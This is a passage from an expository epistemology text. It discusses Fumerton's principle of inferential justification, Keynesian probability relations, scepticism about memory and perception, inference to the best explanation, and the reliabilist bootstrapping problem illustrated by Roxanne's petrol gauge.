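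In *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926, Ramsey makes the objection more general in a passage that Hasan quotes. He says that he does not perceive Keynes's relations, and suspects that other people don't either, because they agree so little about which relation holds between any two given propositions. The simplest cases ought to be the easiest, but nobody claims to be sure what the probability relation is between "This is red" and "That is blue". People do agree that the probability of a coin landing heads is 1/2, but Ramsey says that none of us can say exactly what evidence this probability is relative to.

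Like Ramsey, Fumerton does not think he has ever perceived the relation that inferential justification would require, at least where the evidence does not entail the conclusion. In 1995 he called the Keynesian way of avoiding scepticism "dialectically impregnable", but admitted that he could not quite bring himself to believe that he was acquainted with the relation it depends on. He strongly suspected that the relation philosophers want here is an illusion. According to Danne, he had expressed the same doubt in 1985 and did so again in 2014. He has this doubt even though he has done more than any other philosopher to show what inferential justification would require.

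Danne says this does not undermine his thesis, however embarrassing it might appear. But it is at least evidence against the theory. If nearly everyone justifiably draws conclusions that go beyond the evidence, and doing so requires awareness of the relation of making probable, then that awareness ought to be extremely common. Someone who has spent decades looking for it in his own thinking should have found it. A defender can reply that people often fail to notice what they are aware of, like the man who forgot his pain during a conversation, but that man was not looking for his pain.

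### Hasan's reply to Ramsey

Hasan thinks he *is* aware of some relations of this kind. He grants that he cannot show other people what he is aware of, and that his confidence might come from bias. But he can answer Ramsey's reasons for doubt and offer better examples.

Hasan begins with the lack of agreement. People might disagree about whether a particular claim supports another, or about whether anyone perceives such support. There is plenty of disagreement of the second kind, but it is philosophical. Philosophers also disagree about what people are directly aware of when they look at a tomato, and hardly anyone infers from this that people cannot see tomatoes. As for the first kind, Hasan thinks Ramsey chose his examples badly. The theory does not require a probability relation between every pair of propositions, and Hasan accepts that there may be none between "This is red" and "That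 is blue". Even where there is a relation, we may not be able to see it. Many simple mathematical claims entail others, but discovering this can take a long proof. If the simplicity of the claims does not guarantee that we can see an entailment, we should not expect it to guarantee that we can see a weaker relation.

Hasan's own examples include the following:

- If someone draws a straight stick in perspective, from a viewpoint about which we know nothing, it will very probably appear as a line. It will appear as a point only if she is looking at it exactly end on.
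- Two separate pencils are very unlikely to appear to meet at their tips and form a corner.
- A disc is much more likely to appear as an ellipse than as a perfect circle.
- If a computer gives a random colour to each position in a grid of 1,000 by 1,000, the result will almost certainly be meaningless static. (This example comes from Huemer.)
- If the first 50 balls drawn from an urn are white, it is highly probable that all or nearly all of the balls in it are white.

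Most people will agree with these judgments, and they can do so without running any experiments. Even if the urn turned out to contain 100 black balls and 50 white ones, Hasan would still say that this result had been very improbable given his evidence.

He concedes that the examples may not be cases of directly perceiving a relation between two propositions. In the examples about shapes and colours, we grasp that certain possibilities are *equally* likely, for instance that the viewpoint is as likely to be on one side of the stick as on another, and we calculate the rest. This relies on something like the principle of indifference, that we should treat possibilities as equally probable if we have no evidence favouring any of them. The principle leads to paradoxes if we apply it to everything, as with Ramsey's carpet. Hasan replies that a person can see that it is right in a clear case without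 having a paradox-free general version, just as logic students see that a conclusion follows before they have learned any rules.

The grid example is weaker than it looks. To say that the computer chooses colours at random is already to say that it is as likely to choose one colour as another. It follows by arithmetic that static is overwhelmingly likely, and nobody needs to perceive a relation weaker than entailment. The stick is better evidence, because the claim that it has some appearance from some viewpoint does not imply that all viewpoints are equally likely. Anyone who judges that it will probably appear as a line has added this herself. Hasan would say that she has seen that it is true, while Ramsey could say that she has assumed it, perhaps because she has been looking at sticks all her life. Hasan considers whether shared background knowledge explains why people agree, and answers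 that his case also rests on how the judgments seem from the inside. That is a reason for someone who finds the same thing when she thinks about sticks, but it has less force for Fumerton, who says that he doesn't.

The urn case is most like the mechanic's logbook, and here too Hasan does not think we see the relation directly. He thinks a run of 50 white balls very probably has some explanation, and that the best one is that the urn is mostly white, because any other would need an extra factor to explain why the sample was misleading. In general, he would justify inferences beyond our evidence by comparing explanations in this way. Bayes' theorem guides the comparison, and the a priori part consists of rough judgments about how probable each explanation is to begin with and how well it would account for the evidence. He does not claim to have worked this out rigorously.

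If Hasan is right, the mechanic can rely on a few simple judgments, such as that a steady pattern in 200 engines is unlikely to be a coincidence, and learn everything about pistons from experience. This is easier to believe than the view that he perceives the whole connection between a rattle and a worn rod at once. But it makes his conclusion depend heavily on the engines he has repaired in the past, which he can now access only through his memory and his logbook.

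## Remembering breakfast: whether inference can reach the past and the physical world

To see what could justify the mechanic in trusting his memory of past engines, consider Ruth, who at noon seems to remember eating porridge for breakfast and concludes that she did. A traditional foundationalist will say that she cannot be directly aware of the breakfast, because it is over. On this view, she is directly aware only of her present apparent memory and has to infer from it that she ate the porridge.

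A sceptic can argue that this inference does not justify her conclusion.

1. Ruth's evidence that she ate porridge is that she seems to remember eating it.
2. This evidence does not entail that she ate porridge, since people sometimes seem to remember things that never happened.
3. Evidence of this kind justifies her conclusion only if she is justified in believing that it makes the conclusion probable.
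4. She might infer that it does from the fact that her apparent memories have usually been right. But that is a fact about the past, and she can learn it only by relying on memory.
5. So she is justified in believing that her apparent memory makes her conclusion probable only if she is justified in believing this without inference.
6. She has no noninferential justification for believing it.
7. So she is not justified in believing that she ate porridge.

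Someone who thinks Ruth knows the link between her apparent memory and the past without inference can accept everything up to step 5. The sceptic needs step 6 to conclude that she has no justification at all.

Ruth might object to step 4 that she has other ways to check her memory. There is a dirty bowl in the sink, and her husband saw her eat. Moya and Grimaltos (2000), in *Memory and Justification*, give the similar example of a lecturer who remembers lecturing the day before and can check his timetable or ask the students. Such checks can support particular memories, but not memory in general. The bowl is evidence of breakfast only if Ruth is justified in believing that the sink was empty last night, and her husband's word is evidence only if she is justified in believing that he usually tells the truth. She relies on memory for both beliefs. Pritchard and Ranalli, in *On Metaepistemological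 Scepticism*, quote Fumerton on this difficulty: "You cannot use memory to justify the reliability of memory!"

### Seeming to see a table

The sceptic can use the same argument about the physical world. Ruth seems to see a kitchen table and concludes that there is one in front of her. She could be hallucinating, so her experience does not entail that there is a table. According to Pritchard and Ranalli, Fumerton thinks that a person who hallucinates a table can have the same justification for believing it is there as a person who sees one, and he concludes that nobody is directly aware of facts about physical objects. Direct realists deny this. If Fumerton is right, Ruth needs a link between her experience and the table.

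Past success helps Ruth even less here than it did with memory. To learn that experiences like hers usually go with tables, she would have to observe the tables too, and on this view she has only ever been directly aware of the experiences. Hume pointed out that we can observe one perception regularly following another, but never a perception regularly going with an object. Even a perfect memory would give her only a long record of experiences. Without memory she would not have that record either, which may be why Fumerton suggests that scepticism about the past is more damaging than scepticism about the physical world.

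Doubts about whether inference can reach the past and the physical world are modeled on Hume's argument about induction, or reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. Bread has nourished Ruth whenever she has eaten it, and she expects tomorrow's slice to nourish her too. The past cases don't entail this. She could add the premise that the future will resemble the past, but she can't prove it by logic alone, because supposing that nature will change involves no contradiction. She also can't infer it from experience. The future has resembled the past so far, but this supports the premise only if she already assumes that such patterns continue. Hume concluded that custom, not reasoning, makes us expect the bread to nourish us.

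### Does the argument need clause 2?

Step 3 is clause 2 of the Principle of Inferential Justification. Without it, the sceptic's conclusion does not follow. Under Huemer's rival principle, for example, Ruth's evidence must *in fact* make her conclusion probable, but she need not be justified in believing that it does. The sceptic would then have to show that apparent memories do not make past events probable. Ruth's failure to find a non-circular argument that they do is not evidence that they don't. At most, it means she cannot show that she is justified.

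But the sceptic could weaken clause 2 to require only that Ruth be aware of the link, without having any belief about it, and then say that she is not aware of it. Huemer's argument from prior probabilities raises a related problem without mentioning awareness. How strongly Ruth's apparent memory supports her conclusion depends on how likely it was, before she considered any evidence, that apparent memories are mostly accurate. She cannot settle that by observation, for the reason given in step 4. Huemer avoids scepticism because he thinks people have a priori justification for rejecting the unfavourable priors. Anyone who denies this faces much the same sceptical argument, with or without clause 2.

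### Remembering without inferring

Moya and Grimaltos reject the first step, because they doubt that people infer what happened from how they seem to remember it. In their example of a real inference about the past, a man finds in an old jacket a receipt for a pot of honey from a shop in Teruel, Spain. He remembers being in Teruel but not buying honey, and infers that he bought it. If the receipt had made him remember buying the honey, he would have had nothing to infer, because remembering that he bought it already involves believing that he did. If he only *seemed* to remember buying it, they add, the responsible course would be to look for more evidence before believing it. In neither case would he go straight from "I seem to remember it" to "it happened".

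The sceptic will answer that Ruth could have the same apparent memory whether or not she ate porridge, so she has the same evidence in both cases. Moya and Grimaltos reply that this assumes a state common to true and false memories, which is a substantial theory that needs its own support. This is a fair demand, but Fumerton does not have to say that Ruth goes through an inference. As with Quinton's objection about perception, we still have to ask why an apparent memory is a better reason to believe something than a blow on the head that produces the same belief. If we answer that Ruth is justified because she really remembers, we have to say that a person with an equally vivid false memory has a worse justification, although she could not tell the difference.

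Moya and Grimaltos sympathize with Hookway's complaint that Fumerton stretches an ordinary principle to cover all our beliefs about the past at once. They note that Barry Stroud would probably doubt that anyone can keep ordinary questions from leading to such general ones. On Stroud's view, the sceptic uses the same standards we use every day. Ruth's husband might reasonably ask her how she knows that her memory of breakfast is accurate, and it is hard to say at what point his questions would become unreasonable.

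### A necessary link between memory and the past

Fumerton would reject step 6. In *The Epistemic Role of Testimony* he suggests that vividly seeming to remember a headache makes it likely, other things being equal, that one had it, and that this could be a necessary truth of the kind Keynes described. If so, Ruth might know the link a priori, without needing a record of past successes.

Such a link could be necessary even though people have false memories, because on Keynes's view evidence can support a false conclusion. Fumerton also allows that if Ruth learned that her memory was hopelessly bad, her apparent memory *together with this information* would not make the headache likely.

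Fumerton's discussion of testimony helps to show which links could be necessary. Hearing the sounds "there is a dog outside" does not necessarily make it likely that there is a dog outside, because those sounds could have meant something else. An apparent memory of a headache seems to be about a headache without any convention that makes it so, so its link to a past headache is a better candidate for necessity. But Fumerton says that a principle of this sort should strike us as necessary in the same way as the principle that nothing red all over is also blue all over. Few people will find the link between memory and the past that obvious, and Fumerton himself doubted whether he had ever perceived such a relation.

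Such a link may also justify too much. As Schroer explains in *Memory Foundationalism and the Problem of Unforgotten Carelessness*, this difficulty arises for *memory foundationalism*, the view that seeming to remember something is by itself some justification for believing it. Suppose Ruth once decided, for no good reason, that her neighbour was a dentist. She has forgotten how she came to think so, and now seems to remember that he is one. On this view, she has acquired some justification for a belief that she formed carelessly. A follower of Keynes would face the same objection if he extended the link from headaches to facts of this kind. He could reply that Ruth's evidence has changed, because she used to be able to tell that she was guessing and no longer can. This seems right if justification depends on the evidence a person has now, though it is odd that she can gain justification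 by forgetting.

Fumerton is less hopeful about the table. At the end of a 1980 paper, he wrote that radical empiricists probably have to choose between Hume's scepticism and *phenomenalism*. According to phenomenalism, statements about tables are complicated statements about experiences, such as that if Ruth seemed to reach out, she would seem to feel something hard. Ruth could then support her belief by induction from earlier experiences, without inferring anything beyond experience. But she would have to accept that the table is nothing more than facts about what people would experience, which is hard to believe. Nobody has yet translated statements about physical objects into statements about experiences in detail.

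Fumerton has since admitted that there may be no philosophically satisfying answer to the sceptic about the external world, meaning one that would give what he calls *philosophical assurance*. Pritchard and Ranalli explain the idea with his example of a child who asks why the sky is blue, then why light of that wavelength looks blue, and is not satisfied with "that's just how it is". A philosopher who asks why Ruth may infer a table from her experience will be no more satisfied to be told that it just is a good inference. When a person is acquainted with her own pain, by contrast, the fact that makes her belief true is before her mind, and Fumerton thinks she could not want more. He doubts that people can have this assurance about tables, but this leaves open whether they are justified in some less demanding sense. He still defends his kind of foundationalism, for instance in *The Prospects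 for Traditional Internalism* (2016), and does not think its difficulty with scepticism shows that it is mistaken.

### Inference to the best explanation

Many philosophers think that Ruth can infer that the table exists because its existence best explains her experiences. Russell gave a classic statement of this view in 1912, when he said that life could be a dream but that this hypothesis is less simple than common sense. In *Does Skepticism Presuppose Explanationism?*, Beebe quotes the passage and names Jonathan Vogel, BonJour and Kevin McCain among the view's more recent defenders.

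On this view, Ruth's experiences are orderly in a way that needs explaining. As she seems to walk round the table, the shape she sees changes as the shape of a rectangular object would. If she shuts her eyes and opens them, the table looks as it did before. A real table would explain all this. A demon who controlled her experiences could have produced the same sequence, but he could just as easily have produced any other, so the demon hypothesis gives us no reason to expect this one.

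In *Induction and Reasoning to the Best Explanation* (1980), Fumerton argues that reasoning to the best explanation is not a distinct kind of inference. Someone sees footprints on a beach and reasons that if a man had walked there he would have left footprints, so a man walked there. She could argue in the same way that a cow wearing shoes walked there, since it would have left such footprints too. The two arguments have the same form and true premises, but only the first is good. Fumerton thinks this is because we know that people make most footprints. Adding that premise makes the argument an ordinary induction from past cases. Ruth cannot add a similar premise about tables, because she has never observed a table apart from her experiences and found that it caused them.

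One reply is that a good explanation must do more than imply the evidence. In 1978 the philosopher Paul Thagard proposed that we should prefer theories that explain more kinds of fact, need fewer special assumptions and resemble explanations we already accept. Fumerton agrees that it would be nice if such theories were true, but asks why they should be *more likely* to be true. If we have learned from experience that such theories are usually true, we are relying on induction again. He finds it implausible that we know this a priori.

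He allows one exception. Suppose two theories are each 40% probable on the evidence, and the defender of one has to add a hypothesis that is 50% probable if her theory is true. The enlarged theory is then only 20% probable, so the simpler one is more likely. This follows from the rules of probability, without any special principle about simplicity. But it counts against the demon hypothesis only if that hypothesis was no more probable than the table hypothesis to begin with, which the rules of probability do not establish.

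Defenders of explanation can accept that their view needs a priori support. Hasan, who rejects the frequency view of probability, imagines a world run by a demon where all beliefs about tables are false. He thinks the demon's victims would still have good evidence for believing in tables, since they would have the same experiences as we do. On his view, Ruth must therefore be able to judge a priori that her experiences make it probable that there is a real table.

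The appeal to explanation therefore has the same drawback as Fumerton's answer, because "the best explanation is probably true" is also a claim about what makes what probable. It may still be an improvement, because Ruth, like the mechanic, could rely on a few general judgments about coincidence without seeing a separate link between each kind of experience and each kind of object. But someone could accept those judgments and still doubt whether they make a real table more probable than a demon who produces orderly experiences of one.

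Philosophers disagree about whether inference from experience to its best explanation can vindicate perceptual knowledge. Carter, in *Abduction, Skepticism, and Indirect Realism*, sides with Ernest Sosa against Vogel and thinks it will not. Fumerton (2017), in *Reasoning to the Best Explanation*, concludes that such reasoning does not seem to be a fundamental source of rational belief, and that we must look elsewhere for a satisfying reply to the sceptic.

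### Explaining memory without relying on memory

Ruth faces an extra obstacle if she tries to justify trusting her memory by explaining her experiences, because the argument takes time and by the end she has to remember how it began. BonJour thinks we need memory to keep track of all but the simplest justifications. He therefore denies that anyone could give a non-circular reason for trusting it, and concedes that in a way this leaves us with scepticism.

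Hasan disagrees in *The Reliability of Memory*, building on R. F. Harrod's 1942 argument. Suppose Ruth hears the refrigerator humming and seems to remember that it has hummed for several minutes. If her memory is right, the hum will probably continue for at least another second. It does continue, and because many other things could have happened instead, Harrod thinks the successful prediction is strong evidence that her memory is accurate. She does not have to remember making the prediction, because she can make it and confirm it within the *specious present*, the short stretch of time that a person experiences as now.

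Robert Coburn objected in 1960 that the same successful prediction would also support some hypotheses on which Ruth's memory is wrong. On one such hypothesis, the refrigerator has alternated between ten minutes of humming and ten minutes of silence for ten hours and thirty seconds. The latest hum then began only thirty seconds ago, and her memory of several minutes of humming is false. On Harrod's view, a pattern is more likely to continue the longer it has lasted, so a ten-hour pattern makes the next second of humming more probable than a pattern of a few minutes does. The successful prediction therefore supports the false-memory hypothesis more strongly than the hypothesis that her memory is correct.

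Hasan argues that his version avoids this objection because it appeals to explanation. On his view, the reliability of Ruth's memory best explains why her experience turns out as her apparent memories would lead her to expect. This change seems promising because Coburn's hypothesis requires both a ten-hour pattern and a false memory that happens to lead Ruth to the right prediction, and the pattern does not explain the false memory. Someone who compares explanations can count this coincidence against the hypothesis, while Harrod could consider only how strongly each hypothesis predicted the hum. *Forgetting Memory Skepticism* (2020) also defends an inference to the best explanation. It adds that a sceptic undermines her own challenge if she doubts memory so thoroughly that we would be left with no beliefs or similar attitudes.

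The argument is more convincing for the last few minutes than for breakfast. Ruth's success with the hum supports her recent memory, but she would need a further reason to trust her memory of five hours ago. She would also have to know a priori that patterns tend to continue, as Harrod assumed, or that good explanations are probable. If she does, she can at least begin without first trusting memory, which step 4 was supposed to rule out.

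### BonJour's argument against empiricism

Each of these answers relies on a priori knowledge. BonJour argues in *In Defense of Pure Reason* (1998) that this is unavoidable. Casullo's *The Coherence of Empiricism* (2000) sets out BonJour's argument roughly as follows.

1. Experience directly justifies only beliefs about particular things at particular times and places.
2. If any other beliefs are justified, people must infer them from these.
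3. Experience cannot entirely justify an inference whose conclusion goes beyond it.
4. So either some principles of inference are justified a priori, or scepticism about everything beyond direct experience is true.

BonJour rejects empiricism because he rejects scepticism. The argument resembles Russell's case for his postulates, but Russell did not claim that we know them by rational insight.

Casullo replies that the same argument works against rationalism. Suppose that rational insight directly justifies some beliefs. People must infer any other justified beliefs, and insight cannot entirely justify an inference whose conclusion goes beyond that insight. So either experience justifies some principles of inference, or scepticism is true. Rationalists would reject this conclusion and say that one insight can justify a premise and a different insight can justify the principle of inference.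 But an empiricist can say the same about two experiences.

BonJour therefore has to show that experience cannot justify a principle directly. His reason seems to be that experience presents only particular things, such as this red cup, while principles are general. Rationalists say that in thought we can grasp properties themselves, such as redness, and so see that nothing can be red and green all over. Casullo argues that BonJour explains at most how a thought can be about red *things*. If thinking of red and green things is enough to justify the general claim, it is unclear why experiencing them is not. If thinking of them is not enough, rationalists still have to explain how we grasp the properties.

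Casullo also thinks that BonJour applies a double standard. BonJour asks empiricists who rely on coherence for a reason to think that coherent beliefs tend to be true. When asked the same about rational insight, he answers that an apparent insight is an excellent reason in itself and needs no further support. An empiricist could say this about coherence, and Ruth could say it about her apparent memory. BonJour holds that memory, unlike reason and introspection, does not come with a reason to trust it, but the sceptic will ask why an apparent insight does.

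This strong reply to BonJour shows that rationalists and empiricists have similar difficulty explaining how anyone knows a principle of inference. But Ruth needs an experience that would justify her in believing that apparent memories make past events probable, and the reply does not identify one. Casullo advises rationalists to collect empirical evidence that rational insight is reliable. He intends this to persuade empiricists, who are not sceptics, and it might well do so. A sceptic about memory would object that the evidence would consist largely of records and memories of past insights.

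### Rejecting the sceptic's condition

The answers that appeal to necessary links and to explanation accept the sceptic's demand and try to meet it. In *Skepticism and Internalism*, John Greco calls such answers *cooperative* strategies. *Critical* strategies instead reject some condition on knowledge that the sceptic assumes. Greco argues that we can easily find conditions to reject once we separate the lines of reasoning that sceptics tend to conflate, and that internalists have no plausible cooperative strategy.

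A critical strategy would reject step 3 in Ruth's case. She would then need evidence that supports her conclusion, and perhaps some skill in using it, but she would not need any justification for thinking that the evidence supports the conclusion. Ordinary people can meet this condition, which is a great advantage of the strategy. If the link between her apparent memory and the breakfast is good, Ruth can be justified in believing that she ate porridge without having worked out an answer to Hume.

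Clause 2 had some support that did not come from the sceptic, so anyone who gives it up has to explain why the woman with the chip in her brain seems to be guessing, and the explanation must not also apply to Ruth. An appeal to skill may do this, since Ruth's memory works well. But if it worked badly, she could have the same apparent memories and would notice no difference. An internalist will say that she is in the same position as far as she can tell, and that the very thing she wants to know is whether her memory works well.

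### Does scepticism refute a principle?

Huemer thinks the sceptical argument itself counts against clause 2. In *Fumerton's Principle of Inferential Justification* he argues that we should reject the principle because it would mean that nobody is justified in believing anything by inference, and people plainly are.

Fumerton replies that this begs the question, because the sceptic denies that people are justified in such beliefs. He takes up the general issue in discussing the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm, who held that we have to decide whether to take scepticism seriously and, if we don't, should adjust our principles until they give the results we want. Fumerton objects that if a principle states a necessary truth, it is odd to accept it because "we 'need' it to get where we want to go". He is criticising people who add convenient principles, but the objection applies equally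 to anyone who drops an inconvenient one.

Some philosophers try to avoid the dispute by arguing that scepticism undermines itself. According to Michael Tooley's notes *Michael Huemer on Skepticism*, Huemer thinks that universal scepticism undermines itself but that scepticism about the external world alone does not. In *Reasoning one's Way out of Skepticism*, Rinard argues that scepticism about the external world does undermine itself, since it commits the sceptic to more extreme kinds of scepticism. Scepticism about memory also seems to undermine itself, since the sceptic needs memory to follow her own argument.

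But showing that the sceptic undermines herself does not show that Ruth is justified. Hasan illustrates this with an example of Fumerton's. People in some culture form beliefs by consulting an eight ball, a toy that answers questions. A doubter asks the ball whether it is reliable, and the answer is "No". The people can object that she has no right to rely on this answer, since if it is true, the ball is unreliable. Even so, they obviously have a problem. Similarly, if we trust memory and reason, and use them to conclude that we should not trust memory, we can't ignore that conclusion just because the sceptic has no better method.

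Huemer's argument depends on whether we have better reason to believe that Ruth is justified than to believe clause 2, not on self-refutation. Philosophers often reject a general principle because of its consequences, just as a mathematician rejects a proposed axiom that implies 1 = 2, even though axioms are supposed to be necessary truths. Fumerton also relies on judgments about cases when he argues for his principle, such as the judgment that a person who cannot see an entailment gets no justification from it. If such judgments are evidence, the judgment that Ruth is justified in believing that she ate breakfast should be evidence too, and it is at least as clear. Fumerton could answer that the sceptic has given us a reason to distrust only the judgment about Ruth, but much of that reason comes from clause 2.

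It is therefore too quick to dismiss Huemer's argument as question-begging, but it establishes less than he claims. If Ruth is justified, some step in the sceptic's argument is false, but it need not be clause 2. She might have noninferential justification for the link, as a follower of Keynes would say, or she might infer the link without circularity, as Hasan thinks. To use her case against clause 2, Huemer has to rule out both. Fumerton's admission that he cannot find the Keynesian relation in his own thinking makes this easier, especially for the table. If Hasan is right about what he can see when he thinks about sticks, pencils and urns, Huemer's argument fails, and people can accept clause 2 and still have justified beliefs about what they ate for breakfast.

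## A petrol gauge: reliable inference without awareness of its reliability

Roxanne glances at her petrol gauge, sees that it reads "full" and concludes that the tank is full. The gauge works perfectly, but she has never checked it, and she has no reason to think it reliable or unreliable. Real drivers do have reason to trust their gauges, because they know that manufacturers test them and that they themselves have not run out of petrol with the needle at "half". On Fumerton's principle, Roxanne is not justified in believing that the tank is full, because she is not justified in believing that the reading makes it probable. Externalists can disagree, because she formed her belief in a reliable way.

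### Conditional reliability

Goldman requires a justified belief to come from a process that usually produces true beliefs. In *What is justified belief*, he notices that this is too strict for inference, because good reasoning from false premises often leads to false conclusions. He therefore calls a process *conditionally reliable* if a sufficient proportion of the beliefs it produces are true when the beliefs it starts from are true.

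Suppose that the gauge is right 95 times in 100, but Roxanne has lost her glasses and misreads it half the time. About half of her beliefs about the tank will be false, mostly because of her eyesight. Her inference from the reading to the level is still 95% reliable, given a true belief about the reading.

With her glasses on, Roxanne meets both of Goldman's conditions. Her belief about the reading comes from vision, which is reliable and does not start from beliefs. Her belief about the tank comes from a conditionally reliable process that starts from this justified belief. She does not have to believe anything about the connection between gauges and tanks, so she avoids the endless list of claims about what makes what probable. Huemer's rival principle also drops the awareness requirement, but it requires the evidence to support the conclusion and does not mention reliability.

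Goldman's theory makes justification depend on a belief's history. If someone learned from a good encyclopaedia that Lincoln was born in 1809, then on Goldman's view memory preserves the justification for that belief, even if she has forgotten the source and can no longer defend it. But memory cannot justify a carelessly formed belief, so a person who guesses that her neighbour is a dentist does not become justified in believing it just by forgetting that she guessed.

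A harder question is how to describe the process. In the two garages with rattling engines, inferring a worn rod from a rattle is right 82% of the time for taxis, 49% for family cars, and 72% for all the cars together. A mechanic's inference about a taxi can be described as an inference about taxis or about cars in general, and its reliability differs between the two descriptions. Philosophers call this the *generality problem*, and Goldman admits that he cannot say precisely which description counts.

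### Children and animals

A four-year-old hears a key in the lock and concludes that her father is home. A dog sees its owner take down the lead and expects a walk. Both seem to have reasons for their expectations, but neither can think about probability. Cases like these are the basis of an objection to Fumerton's principle.

1. The child is justified in believing that her father is home, and her justification is inferential.
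2. If clause 2 is true, she must also be justified in believing that the sound makes this probable.
3. Nobody is justified in believing something that she cannot think.
4. The child cannot think that one thing makes another probable.
5. So clause 2 is false.

Fumerton could question step 3, because he is concerned with the reasons people have, and the child may have reasons that she cannot put into thoughts. But he also holds that a person gets no justification from an entailment too complicated for her to understand. If complexity can prevent someone from having a justification, lacking the concepts should too.

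He could also deny step 1 and say that the child's belief is merely true and useful. This seems harsh, since she would not have expected her father if she had heard the doorbell. He may be able to avoid the objection if he requires awareness of the link rather than a belief about it, and if such awareness needs no concepts. Externalists can much more easily count her belief as justified, because her father usually appears after the sound of the key and her habit of expecting him is conditionally reliable.

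The objection shows that the child's belief has something in its favour that a guess would lack, but it does not show that this is reliability, or that adults with good reasons have nothing more in favour of their beliefs.

### Reliable processes that do not seem to justify

Hasan and Fumerton's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes several cases in which reliability seems insufficient for justification. In one, due to BonJour, Norman has a reliable power of clairvoyance but no idea that he has it. One day he finds himself believing, without evidence, that the President is in New York. Most people judge this belief unjustified.

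Jack Lyons gives another case, which concerns inference. While a man sleeps, scientists implant a device that takes some of his reliable beliefs about his surroundings as input, selects a complicated theorem of logic at random, and makes him believe it. Since theorems are always true, the process is as conditionally reliable as possible. But the man has no better reason to believe the theorems than if he had picked them at random himself.

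Goldman later replied that people like Norman do have reasons to distrust their beliefs, but critics, including other reliabilists, answer that we can change the examples to remove those reasons. In the theorem example, a reliabilist needs an account of inference that excludes the device without requiring the man to be aware of any connection. The account could require the process to respond to some relation between premises and conclusion, which a random choice does not do. Kearl's appeal to competence is another possibility.

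### How Roxanne comes to trust her gauge

Jonathan Vogel, the American epistemologist who invented Roxanne in 2000, grants the reliabilist that Roxanne is justified in believing that the tank is full. He then asks what else she could become justified in believing. Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* and Briesen's *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* set out her reasoning in much the same way.

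1. The gauge reads "full". She sees this, and her eyesight is reliable.
2. The tank is full. She infers this from the reading, and because the gauge works, the inference is conditionally reliable.
3. So the gauge is right on this occasion. This follows from 1 and 2.
4. She does the same every day for a month. The reading changes, but each time she concludes that it matches the tank. So the gauge has been right every time.
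5. So the gauge is reliable. This is an ordinary induction from a long record of success.

Every step uses a process that reliabilists accept. Yet Roxanne started with no justification for believing that her gauge was reliable, and seems to have acquired one just by reading it, without ever checking the tank itself. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*, after the idea of lifting oneself off the ground by one's own bootstraps.

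### Which step is suspect?

The natural step to blame is the induction in step 5. In 2010 Jonathan Weisberg proposed a "No Feedback" rule for inductive reasoning. Roughly, a person cannot draw conclusions from her evidence and then use them to support a further claim that the evidence did not support by itself. Roxanne's evidence is a list of readings, such as "full, three-quarters, half", which gives no support to the claim that the gauge is reliable.

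But Titelbaum shows that she can bootstrap without induction. Suppose she knows that the gauge is either always right or always wrong. After a single reading she concludes that the tank is full, so the gauge is right this time, and therefore always right. Anyone who accepts steps 1 and 2 could block this reasoning only by denying that she may believe what her justified beliefs jointly entail. She would then be justified in believing that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, but not that the gauge is right, which is very hard to accept.

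That leaves step 2, the inference from the reading to the tank, where Briesen locates the circularity. The inference is justified only if the gauge is reliable, which is what Roxanne goes on to conclude. Under Fumerton's principle, she can't justifiably make this inference, since she has no justification for thinking that the reading has anything to do with the tank. The same follows from his simpler point about unstated premises, because she is relying on the claim that gauges like hers are usually right, which she has no reason to believe.

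Goldman could perhaps also deny that Roxanne is justified in inferring the level of the tank from the reading on the gauge. He suggests that only *content-neutral* processes matter, meaning those that can start from beliefs about anything. His example is a person who believes whatever the Pope asserts. Goldman does not think these beliefs would be justified even if the Pope were infallible, and his restriction excludes the process because it works only on beliefs about what the Pope asserts. Roxanne's inference looks just as narrow. If only general processes such as deduction and induction count, she needs a premise about gauges, and a reliabilist can agree with Fumerton that she isn't justified. Goldman offers the restriction only as a plausible suggestion, and it does not help with perception, since a person who looks at a table does not start from any belief.

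### A test that cannot fail

Titelbaum asks why bootstrapping is bad, since not everyone agrees that arguing in a circle is always a fault. He suggests that an investigation cannot support a claim if it had no chance of undermining the claim. Suppose, for example, that half of all gauges like Roxanne's are always right, and the other half are right only half the time.

If she checks with a dipstick for ten days and the gauge is right every day, a faulty gauge would have had only a (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, chance of producing that result. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that her gauge is good rises from 50% to about 99.9%. If she consults only the gauge, she will record ten matches whichever kind she has, so the probability stays at 50%. A reliabilist may object that her evidence is not just that she *recorded* a match, because she is justified in believing that the tank really was full.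 But she would have made the same record with a faulty gauge.

Titelbaum calls a procedure like hers a *no-lose investigation* of a claim. A person undertakes one if

- she is not yet justified in believing the claim,
- she knows that the investigation will not justify her in believing that the claim is false, and
- she knows that, if the claim is true, the investigation will justify her in believing it.

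He illustrates the idea with a king who has heard an unreliable rumour that a visiting jester, Giacomo, is a ladies' man. The king orders Giacomo to describe his conquests truthfully if he has had any and to invent convincing ones if he has not. Giacomo is in fact a ladies' man, and his stories are true. But it would be absurd if the king could acquire a justified belief by ordering favourable evidence. Roxanne's investigation meets the same conditions if she knows that reliabilism is true and can predict how she will reason.

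### Can a reliabilist reject the whole chain?

Briesen defends reliabilism by arguing that bootstrapping as a whole is an unreliable process. Suppose a hundred drivers, fifty of them with broken gauges, reason as Roxanne does. All hundred will conclude that their gauges are reliable, and fifty will be wrong.

Vogel anticipated this reply and objected that anyone can make a process look reliable or unreliable by describing it suitably. Briesen answers that this is only the generality problem, which reliabilists have to solve anyway. A tree-spotter who recognises a maple through a closed window uses a reliable method if we describe it as identifying maples by their appearance, but an unreliable one if we describe it as classifying trees behind solid obstructions. A good solution must fit our judgment that the tree-spotter is justified, and it can also fit our judgment that Roxanne isn't.

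This is a fair reply to Vogel, but it weakens the theory. Reliability was supposed to explain why some beliefs are justified, but here our judgment about who is justified helps to choose the process whose reliability we measure. The reliabilist also has to add something to Goldman's account, which requires only that each step be reliable and that the beliefs it starts from be justified. And if we judge Roxanne by how drivers with unchecked gauges generally do, her belief about the tank in step 2 is also in doubt, because half of the hundred drivers have broken gauges.

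### Fumerton's complaint

Roxanne can check her petrol gauge with a dipstick, but any check on perception as a whole would use perception again. Someone might still reason, "I seemed to see a tree, and there was a tree. I seemed to see a bus, and there was a bus. So my perception is reliable." This person learned that there was a tree by looking. If perception is in fact reliable, reliabilists seem committed to saying that her premises justify her conclusion.

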